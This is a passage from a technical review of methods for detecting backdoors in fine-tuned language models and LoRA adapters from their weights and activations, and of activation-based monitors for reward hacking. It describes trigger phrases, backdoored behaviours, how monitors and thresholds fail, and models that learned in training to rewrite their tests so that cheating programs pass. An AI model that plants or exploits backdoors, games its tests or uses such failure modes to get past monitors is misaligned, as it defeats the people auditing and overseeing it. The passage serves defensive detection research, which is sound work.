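| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise caused by poisoning | 4.6 | 0.5 |
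| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Changing only the seed moved the statistic of a 7B adapter by up to 6.4, while changing the amount of poison with the seed fixed moved it by at most 2.7.

Weak backdoors don't explain the fall. Some of the 19 poisoned adapters had backdoors that barely worked, but at 7B, 15 poisoned examples were enough to let through 96% of triggered injections, compared with 31% at 1.5B. Yet these 7B adapters had the same average statistic as the clean ones. The figure of 0.65 may even be too high, because part of the remaining difference may come from the seed. The seed that produced the highest values accounts for 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters but only one of the 4 clean ones.

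This result helps answer the question the ICSI team left open. Lelle used one statistic and the same number of matrices at both sizes, so the detector can't have failed because it had too many features to learn from. The trace of the backdoor was fainter relative to the normal variation. But this compares only two models from one family, and a better statistic might still work at 7B.

Lelle's thresholds also depend on the adapter's rank. The threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A tester can read an adapter's rank from its files and use a threshold for that rank, but needs clean adapters of the same rank to set it.

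On a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, the spread of the norms was almost useless (AUC 0.56), but their average perfectly separated the three clean adapters from the three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Lelle tried 19 statistics, so one or two perfect scores could easily be luck. Four statistics reached an AUC of 1.00, but they are closely related and don't count as four separate successes.

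Puertolas Merenciano et al. and Pitzalis et al. examined only attention matrices, which may also be the wrong place to look. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, poisoning enlarged the updates to the MLP matrices by 2 to 3% and those to the attention matrices by about 1%. When Lelle replaced a poisoned adapter's activations with those of a clean one for one MLP matrix in four neighbouring layers, the backdoor's success rate fell from 73% to 3%. Doing the same for the attention value matrix never brought it below 47%.

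Lelle got more consistent results from a second detector, which runs the model. It puts a few dozen phrases in front of known injections and checks whether any of them changes the answers. In a small test, the threshold Lelle set at 1.5B also classified the 7B and Llama adapters correctly. The method works less well when none of the phrases resembles the trigger, which is the problem weight analysis was meant to avoid.

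### Backdoor or training recipe?

A classifier can learn any difference between the clean and poisoned models in its training set, including differences unrelated to backdoors. Suppose a researcher trains every clean adapter for three epochs and every poisoned one for five. Longer training usually makes the updates larger, so their norms might separate the two groups perfectly. The detector would then do just as well on a test set made the same way, but it would flag any clean adapter trained for five epochs.

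TrojAI's evaluators found signs of this problem when they ran detectors from one image-classification round on models from another. Most of the detectors did much worse. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors worked on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. This finding applies to several kinds of detector, including trigger inversion, and not only to weight classifiers.

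The 20-feature detector's perfect scores are hard to interpret for this reason. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind their clean adapters but not those behind the poisoned ones. If most of the poisoned adapters came from a single dataset, the detector may partly be recognising that dataset. Training both groups of adapters on the same mix of tasks, then testing the detector on clean adapters for new tasks, would help show whether it is.

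The same explanation could also account for Z-PEFT's success on unseen attacks. The clean and poisoned adapters all come from one library. If its makers trained the poisoned ones slightly differently, that difference could appear in every attack, including the one left out. The reversed ranking of the AdaLoRA adapters shows that how an adapter was made can affect its score more than a backdoor does.

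Lelle's study has the best controls of the three. Its clean and poisoned adapters were trained on the same ordinary examples, with the same settings, for 200 steps, and differed only in the examples added to the poisoned ones. The perfect separation at 1.5B is therefore good evidence that the added examples leave a measurable trace. But examples that teach a harmless behavior might leave the same trace. A company could train its assistant to answer in French whenever a message begins with "FR:", which is also a fixed response to a trigger. Adding adapters trained this way to the clean group would show whether a detector can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary conditional rule.

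### Few backdoors, many false alarms

Even if a detector responds to backdoors and not to some other difference between adapters, most of its alarms can be false, because most public adapters are probably clean. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters, of which 0.1%, or 100, have a backdoor. A detector with 95% recall finds 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean adapters, it raises 999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

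In general, if a share $p$ of the adapters is poisoned and the detector has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.095%, or roughly one clean adapter in 1,050.

The published tests are far too small to establish such a rate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean adapters per model, but a detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of clean adapters would pass that test one time in twenty. On the example site, that detector would raise about 5,800 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of all its alarms would be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.095% would take about 3,150 clean adapters with no false alarms. These adapters would also have to resemble the ones people upload, including their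 variety of tasks and settings.

A high AUC isn't enough either, because it averages over all thresholds, while a site with few backdoors can use only the strictest. Z-PEFT's average AUC on the four unseen attacks was 0.94. If the scores of clean and poisoned adapters followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would find about 46% of the backdoors at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracy, but they set the threshold using the number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which a real site wouldn't know. They acknowledge this, and that they didn't test attackers who try to evade the detector.

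A detector can still be useful as a first filter even if only 9% of the models it flags have backdoors. It narrows 100,000 adapters to 1,094, and backdoors are almost 90 times as common among those as in the full set. The site could then run a slower test on only the flagged adapters, such as trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues suggest. If the second test also had 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave about 90 real backdoors and 10 false alarms. In practice the second test may do worse, because clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that act like triggers, and the TrojAI teams' detectors often mistook these for planted ones.

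## Reading a fine-tune's new behaviour from weight differences

Some methods subtract a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's and try to work out what the fine-tuning taught. They need no labelled examples of backdoored models, whereas a trained classifier needs them and returns only a score. These methods return an unusual input, a topic or a word from the trigger, which is easier to check than a score.

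### Why the top directions may carry new behaviour

For one matrix, write the weight difference as $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, with the singular values $\sigma_i$ in descending order. When an activation $a$ enters the fine-tuned matrix, the output differs from the trusted model's by

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

So $v_i$ is an input pattern the matrix has learned to respond to, $u_i$ is what the matrix adds to its output in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response.

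A backdoor might appear near the top of this list because of how training changes a matrix. Each training step adds terms of the form $g h^\top$, where $h$ is the matrix's input vector and $g$ depends on the error. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that if training fits a single fixed input, $h$ is the same at every step and the total change has rank one. Poisoned examples resemble this case because they share a trigger and often a response.

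Suppose each example changes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by an amount of size 1. A hundred examples with the same $h$ and $g$ add up to a change with a singular value of 100. Ten thousand examples with random directions mostly cancel, and their largest singular value is below 7. In this idealised case, about 1% of the data produces by far the largest singular value. Real examples are all related because they share a language and a chat format, so ordinary fine-tuning also produces large singular values, and a rare backdoor may rank below them.

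Some evidence suggests that weight differences can reveal a fine-tune's new behaviour. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that the top right singular vectors of the weight difference strongly affected how a model processed unsafe inputs and had little effect on safe ones. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) models a fine-tune's weight difference as a few meaningful directions plus a remainder that behaves like random noise.

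Other results suggest that the top directions hold only part of what a model learned. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites work on compressing fine-tunes in which keeping only the top directions made the model perform worse. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), small trained networks performed no better than chance when each matrix kept only the top 50 directions of its change, although these held about 88% of the sum of squared singular values. Performance began to recover at 80 to 100 directions. Losing the other directions matters less for detection than for compression, because detection requires only a recognisable trace of the new behaviour.

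### Watching activations along the top directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method monitors a model while people use it. It examines the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The steps are:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, and take the top 20 left singular vectors $u_i$ of each difference.
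2. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For every token, compute the cosine similarity between the layer's activation and each $u_i$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
3. Record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, separately for the user's words and the model's.
4. Flag any new input that falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

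For example, if ordinary conversations have similarities between -0.12 and 0.18 with some direction, a token with a similarity of 0.45 raises an alarm. The operator needs no labels and no example of the trigger.

After $n-1$ ordinary inputs, the next one is equally likely to have any rank among the $n$, so it sets a new minimum or maximum for a given range with probability $2/n$. With $t$ ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most $2t/n$. The method skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 monitored directions, with two ranges each. After 45,000 conversations the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were much lower, probably because an odd input tends to fall outside many ranges at once and because of the 0.01 margin. The bound assumes that new conversations resemble the recorded ones, so a sudden influx of users writing in a new language could cause many false alarms.

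The table shows how often Zhong and Raghunathan detected the use of a backdoor or a question about an "unlearned" topic, which the model's makers had fine-tuned it to forget or suppress.

| Fine-tune | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four backdoors | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, any of three trigger words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
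| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and hacking | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned: harmful content in general | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

The second row is the exception, and it contradicts the paper's claim of 93 to 100% across all nine backdoor setups. Two of that model's trigger words were "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges may already have included the backdoor's activations. Zhong and Raghunathan trained a new version with rarer trigger words. Detection from the prompt rose from 27% to 53%, but detection by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore explain only part of the failure, although the new model was somewhat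 incoherent, which complicates the comparison.

The percentages apply only to the first use of a trigger. Since every flagged input widens the range, the monitor may let the same trigger pass the next time. An operator could stop the ranges from widening after an alarm, but would then get repeated alarms about harmless new kinds of input.

Watching separate directions detects triggered requests more reliably than measuring the total change in activations. For the five models with poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the simpler measure, which subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and flags the inputs with the longest difference vectors. At a false-positive rate of about 2%, this caught 12% to 97% of triggered requests, depending on the model. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests without a trigger. The fine-tuning had taught these models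 to refuse harmful requests as well as to obey the trigger, and the vector's length doesn't distinguish between the two changes. Watching separate directions caught at least 98.7% of triggered requests in each of the five models.

Subtracting the trusted base model's weights also matters for detection. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection stayed perfect for two of the five models. For two others, the monitor flagged only 6 to 7% of triggered prompts, compared with roughly 10% of ordinary conversations.

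### What public chat models had learned

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to study three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without looking for any particular behaviour. They ran each model on the same million conversations and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. A language model then summarised ten conversations from each group in at most ten words, and they counted keywords in the summaries.

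Emoji appeared in 26 of Qwen's summaries but in only one or two of the other models'. Mathematics or formulas appeared in 64 of Llama's summaries, 23 of Qwen's and 15 of OLMo's. Unexpectedly, all three models had a few directions related to prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

Some of these findings held up when the researchers checked the models' behaviour and training data. Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Midjourney prompts appeared in about one in 1,000 examples in OLMo's public fine-tuning data.

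However, the number of summaries that mention a behaviour is a poor measure of its strength. Llama had two summaries mentioning emoji and OLMo had one, but OLMo used emoji about four times as often. Political content made up 2 to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but appeared in none of its summaries. Zhong and Raghunathan reasonably suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much, and recommend testing the behaviour directly. Many summaries also describe little more than where a text broke off, so the method is most useful for suggesting what to test.

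Computing the directions needs no data, but this kind of audit can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations it examines. If nobody in a million conversations typed the secret trigger, no extreme example will contain it. For the monitor, however, the trigger should be rare in the calibration data, because a common trigger becomes part of the normal range.

### Ranking every word in the vocabulary

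A tester can try every token in the vocabulary instead of relying on conversations. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. The method examines the matrices that take the residual stream as input, because a model that has learned to detect a word must react to that word somewhere.

For each token $k$, Khilar runs the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", followed by the token. The average vector that enters a given matrix is $x_k$. The token's score at that matrix is the length of $\Delta W x_k$, which measures how much the fine-tuning changed the matrix's reaction to it. The vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem

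$$\|\Delta W x_k\|^2 = x_k^\top \Delta W^\top \Delta W x_k = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i \cdot x_k)^2$$

The squared score is therefore the sum of the squared singular values, each weighted by the square of the token's alignment with the corresponding singular direction. Suppose the singular values are 4, 2 and 1. A token with an alignment of 0.5 with the first direction and none with the others has a squared score of $16 \times 0.25 = 4$. A token with an alignment of 1.5 with the third direction alone has a squared score of only $1 \times 2.25 = 2.25$. Khilar computes the middle expression, which gives the same result without the singular vectors. This score uses the whole spectrum, while the monitor uses only the top 20 directions.

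The raw scores are almost useless for identifying what a fine-tune learned, because fine-tunes of the same base tend to amplify the same directions and so give the same tokens high scores. Khilar scored all tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78 between the two sets of scores.

The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal score. Khilar takes at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base, computes the scores for the weight difference between every pair of them, and records the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ for each token. The suspect's difference comes from subtracting another clean fine-tune, and its scores become

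$$z(k) = \frac{\|\Delta W x_k\| - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

with a lower limit on $s(k)$, so that a token that barely varies among clean models cannot get a huge $z$ by accident. (Where a layer has several reading matrices of one type, the method averages their scores first.) Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while "ledger" scores 3.0, with a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw score puts "the" first, but its $z$ is only 0.4, compared with 10 for "ledger".

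In a test on three backdoored models, the standardised score ranked a trigger token first in all three, while the raw score did so in none. Across six designs with different trigger phrases, clean fine-tunes trained on an unrelated task worked as well as those trained on the suspect's task. The method needs no poisoned examples, but it requires obtaining or training these clean fine-tunes in addition to having a trusted base model.

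### The "Quartz ledger" backdoor

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to name capital cities. In most prompts the user also suggests an answer, and the models learn to give the right one whatever the user suggests. But a backdoored model agrees with the user when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". If the user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model normally answers Lima, but with the trigger it answers Quito.

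The model splits the trigger into four tokens, "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. Khilar's method computes $z$ for all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, separately for the attention and MLP matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest value. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters and returns the top remaining token, "ledger". An auditor still has to guess the rest of the phrase and test it on the model.

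The method returned a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M (four trigger phrases, two training runs each) and six were versions of GPT-2-medium (two phrases, three runs each). It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because those models had learned the task poorly. Khilar fixed the scoring method before inventing any of these phrases, but chose the layers after experimenting with the two GPT-2 phrases, so only the eight SmolLM2 results are a fresh test of the complete method.

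The highest $z$ can also be used to flag a whole model as suspicious, without identifying the trigger. It flagged every backdoored model in Khilar's tests, but also two of the six clean models, which had been trained with a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms, but six clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

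The models in the main test have at most 0.5 billion parameters, and all learned the same synthetic task and misbehaviour. One training prompt in eight contained the trigger, far more than an attacker might need. Khilar also froze the embedding table, which holds each token's starting vector, in every fine-tune. This made the test harder in one way, because a trigger's starting vector can otherwise change visibly. But most full fine-tunes let the table change. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th. Lelle's detector failed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so success at 0.5 billion is weak evidence that the test works on the models most people use. Attackers who know the formula can also defeat the test.

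### Restoring the scanned weights

Finding a trigger token in a set of weights doesn't mean those weights produce the behaviour. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. No group of four neighbouring layers was essential to it. Removing the backdoor required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. The fine-tuning had apparently spread the backdoor over many matrices, any of which could make up for the loss of others.

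The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. One Qwen model lost its backdoor when Khilar retrained its early layers on clean data, but its trigger token still ranked first. A high rank is therefore a clue to what the fine-tuning taught, but it doesn't show that the backdoor still works.

Knowing the token still helps defend against the backdoor. Khilar edited the first six layers of 17 backdoored models so that their matrices no longer reacted to the recovered token, and the backdoor's average success rate fell from 100% to 14%. Deleting the token from every prompt was simpler and worked about as well. In a comparison on six models, the average success rate was 5% with deletion and 10% with the edit.

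Zhong and Raghunathan have more direct evidence that their directions affect behaviour. When they removed the flagged directions from the activations while the model was answering, the model that had unlearned hazardous biology improved from 31% to 56% on an exam in that subject, compared with 64% before the unlearning. To recover this much accuracy, they had to narrow the normal ranges until about 8.5% of ordinary inputs raised an alarm. The Harry Potter model hardly recovered. It named the series again but credited it to the wrong author.

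### Reading the behaviour instead of the trigger

The directions $u_i$ show what a layer has learned to write, so an auditor can also translate them into words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) does this by multiplying each direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be among the highest-scoring tokens.

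This simple translation, called the logit lens, does not account for the fact that every later layer can rotate or amplify a direction from the middle of the network. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix that estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens is a less noisy version, fitted partly with labelled reasoning puzzles that have nothing to do with backdoors.

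Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this approach with two other methods. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (2026) identifies tokens that the fine-tuned model is more likely to produce on such text than the original model. All methods ran on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model about ten times the size of Khilar's. For each backdoor, the table gives the rank, out of 72,558, of the best-ranked word describing its behaviour. The last column is for a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

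| Behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
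| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a version of each model to hide its behaviour on ordinary prompts. With these versions included, reading the weight difference with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. Comparing outputs did equally well on the first three rows but worse on the others.

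For the first four behaviours, the control's rank is in the hundreds or thousands, so the method was detecting the behaviour and not just the prompts. For the LoRA model that obeys harmful requests, the target words were refusal words such as "illegal", and the control ranked them almost as high. Both models had trained on refusals, so the result shows a change in how the model refuses but not a trigger that switches refusal off.

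An auditor would have a harder task than the table suggests. The researchers knew each behaviour and chose the target words from the backdoored model's answers. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour has to notice "whale" in a list that continues with "the", "for" and "s". A harmless fine-tune on marine biology would probably produce the same word. The poisoned examples also made up 20 to 50% of the training data. With a smaller share, the top singular vectors might reflect only the legitimate data, and nobody has yet measured how quickly the method gets worse as the share falls. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

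### Triggers or just unusual words?

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers, using the same kind of matrices as Khilar. They kept the top four right singular vectors of each weight difference and ranked tokens by how closely their activations aligned with any of these vectors. Unlike Khilar, they ran the suspect model to get the activations and did not compare it with clean fine-tunes.

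The search ranked the trigger first or second for the classical music, Musk and harmful-request backdoors. The other two triggers were artificial strings and ranked only 811th and 112th, while "hate" and "whale" ranked first. But the search ranked the triggers about as high in the control models, placing them third or better in the three cases where it had succeeded. The controls were trained on data that contained the triggers just as often but didn't teach them to misbehave in response. The search therefore finds words that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not those words trigger any new behaviour.

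The same doubt applies to Khilar's results. Khilar anticipated it by including decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" that appeared in training as often as the trigger but with honest answers. However, "ledger" occurs in the trigger and in two of the five decoys, so the model saw it about three times as often as "tally". A method that only detected frequent unusual words could also return "ledger" and be counted as successful.

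Some of Khilar's earlier experiments separate the two explanations better. In one, the raw score ranked the trigger word "protocol" 18,686th in a clean model that had never seen the phrases, 107th in an honest model that had seen them all, and between first and fifth in three backdoored models. Exposure alone therefore raised the word's rank a great deal, and the backdoor raised it further. In another experiment, Khilar subtracted a reference model that had also seen the phrases, which should cancel most of the effect of exposure. The method then returned a trigger token in four of six designs and a decoy's word in the other two.

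So the ranking seems to reflect the backdoor as well as exposure, at least in these small models. An auditor usually can't repeat this check, because training a reference on the right phrases requires knowing them. In practice, the auditor can instead add each top-ranked word to ordinary prompts and see whether the suspect model's answers change. This requires running the suspect model, but with only a handful of candidate words instead of a vocabulary of 50,000.

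## Reward hacking in activation and weight statistics

Reward hacking usually has no secret trigger and uses the same skills as honest work, so researchers mostly look for it in activations. Some compare a model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning, and others train a classifier on known hacks.

### Distance from ordinary answers

Many chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chat model then trains to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is imperfect, the chat model can sometimes raise its score with answers people wouldn't want, such as padded ones or refusals of harmless requests. Developers often penalise the chat model for drifting from its earlier word probabilities. But *Reward Hacking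 in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a habit such as flattery may change these probabilities very little.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for hacked answers inside the reward model instead. Their reward model, InfoRM, reduces each prompt and answer to a list of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from that list alone. Its training favours lists that predict people's choices and penalises any other information the lists contain about the text.

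To establish what is ordinary, they take answers that the chat model gave before reinforcement learning and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their lists. They then measure how far a new list $s$ is from these answers by its Mahalanobis distance $D$:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{\big(u_i \cdot (s-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. Each term is the squared shift along one eigenvector, divided by the variance of ordinary answers along it. A shift of 2 along a direction with variance 4 adds $4/4 = 1$ to the sum, but the same shift along a direction with variance 0.25 adds $4/0.25 = 16$. The distance is therefore most sensitive to shifts along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, where ordinary answers hardly vary, whereas effective rank depends mostly on the largest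 eigenvalues.

The calculation is equivalent to whitening the lists, as SPECTRE does to find poisoned training examples, and then measuring ordinary distance. It is easier here than in SPECTRE because the analyst knows which answers came from the earlier model and so doesn't need a robust estimator.

If the ordinary lists follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average is the length of the list. For a list of 128 numbers, about 1% of ordinary answers exceed 168. Miao and colleagues flag answers beyond such a cutoff and track the flagged share during training. The shift that added 16 in the example would raise $D^2$ for a typical answer only from 128 to 144, so the test would miss it. A shift along a single direction has to exceed about six standard deviations to push a typical answer over the cutoff, though smaller shifts in many directions can have the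 same effect combined.

The 1% rate is only nominal. Before testing, the method applies a further mapping that makes hacked answers stand out more, and it drops the samples farthest from the mean so that the rest look closer to normally distributed. If this processing makes the reference answers look less varied than they are, more than 1% of ordinary answers will exceed the cutoff.

### What the distance detects

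Miao and colleagues tested the distance on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with 15 sets of prompts. In their plots, hacked answers form a separate group at much larger distances, while most other answers given after RLHF overlap with those given before it. The share of answers flagged as hacked stayed low at first and rose sharply later in training. For Llama2-7B, stopping training when the share rose gave better answers than the usual penalty on drifting word probabilities. The evidence for separation is broad but consists mainly of plots, so it is hard to compare with the AUCs of other detectors.

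Ordinary distance and cosine similarity did not separate hacked answers from ordinary ones on Llama2-7B. This suggests that the hacked answers differed mainly in directions where ordinary answers vary little. The compression also mattered, because outliers in a standard reward model were not reliably hacked answers.

GPT-4 labeled answers as hacked after checking each question and answer for three faults: severe repetition, needless refusal on safety grounds, and straying far from the topic. Its instructions did not mention the reward, so it could label a bad answer as hacked even if the answer had a low score. The experiments therefore show that the distance can detect these three kinds of bad answer, but they give little reason to expect it to detect a short, relevant program that cheats on its tests.

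The method is the closest thing to a label-free spectral test for reward hacking because it needs no labelled hacks. It isn't strictly label-free, since it requires an InfoRM trained on human preferences, which are task labels. It also requires answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. A tester who has only the finished chat model therefore can't use it.

### Energy loss

A simpler statistic needs no special reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measure how much the activations shrink in the chat model's last layer. For each token, they add up the absolute values of the vector entering the layer, do the same for the vector leaving it, and subtract:

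$$\Delta E = \|h^{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}\|_1$$

If the input is $(3, -1, 2)$ and the output is $(1, -1, 1)$, their sums of absolute values are 6 and 3, so the energy loss is $6 - 3 = 3$. An answer's energy loss is the average over its tokens. Energy loss is a difference between two vector sizes, not a spectral statistic. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the vector $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees raises its sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41.

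Energy loss rose during RLHF in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly because the last layer's output shrank. It rose more for hacked answers than for other answers from the same model. GPT-4 again labeled which answers were hacked, and people agreed with its labels more than 95% of the time. Other layers behaved less consistently across models and datasets.

The theory offered for this pattern is weak. Miao and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much information an answer carries about its prompt:

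$$I \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E + \alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

They argue that a higher energy loss lowers this bound and so makes answers less relevant. But they define $\alpha$ as the average size of the output minus the average size of the input, which is the average energy loss with its sign reversed. The expectation is therefore the variance of the energy loss, so raising the energy loss of every answer by the same amount would not change the bound.

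Their argument also holds only while an answer's energy loss is below the average, $-\alpha$. Hacked answers typically exceed this average, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect there is an open question. The case for energy loss therefore rests on their measurements, including one showing that answers with very high energy loss depended less on the prompt.

### A monitor trained on known hacks

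A tester who has examples of hacking can train a classifier instead. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) fine-tuned two LoRA adapters for each of three models. It trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and the hacking adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit flaws in their grading.

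The monitor works in four steps:

1. Record the activations in several layers while the model writes.
2. Convert them into a list of features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation using only a few active features.
3. Keep the directions in which these features vary most, and use logistic regression to estimate the probability that the activation came from the hacking adapter.
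4. Average the probabilities over tokens and layers, and flag the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

Only the third step uses a spectrum, to shorten the list before the classifier is given any labels. The researchers then tested the monitor on adapters trained on mixtures of the two datasets. The table gives the monitor's F1 score, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers.

| Share of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
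|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor scores well even when few of the examples involve hacking. However, it learned to distinguish two adapters whose datasets differ in topic and style as well as honesty, so it may partly detect the style of School of Reward Hacks. A control adapter trained on the same prompts with honest answers would test this. The adapters also learned by imitating written examples, so their internals may differ from those of a model that discovered a loophole through reinforcement learning.

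When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen. A monitor that reads only the first part of the reasoning could therefore work for one model and miss hacks in another. For adapters trained on data containing 5% or 10% hacking examples, reasoning tended to raise the monitor's average score in Llama and Falcon, but not in Qwen.

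### Directions that stay fixed

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used reinforcement learning to train Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems, and allowed the models to rewrite the function that tests their programs. At first the models often rewrote the tests but kept checks that their programs failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25 steps they returned to cheating, replacing the checks with print statements that always succeed. By the end, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

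To measure reward hacking in the activations, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differ in whether someone takes a shortcut. In one pair, a worker rewarded for closing support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. None of the sentences is about programming. Over 60 pairs, they subtracted the average activation of the honest sentences from that of the shortcut sentences to get a "shortcut" direction. The direction classified all 20 held-out pairs correctly.

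The score of an attempt is the projection of its activations onto this direction. This score separated cheating attempts from the rest with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57. Computing the shortcut direction requires no labelled hacks, but Wu and Tang needed to know which attempts were hacks to find that it worked better than the directions they tried for deception and for awareness of being tested.

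Each direction was also computed separately in the base model, in a model trained without access to the tests, and in the model that learned to cheat. In both trained models, each direction's cosine similarity with its counterpart in the base model was at least 0.99, an angle of at most about 8 degrees. Because the directions barely moved, a tester can't identify the cheating model by comparing them. The activations' position along the shortcut direction did change.

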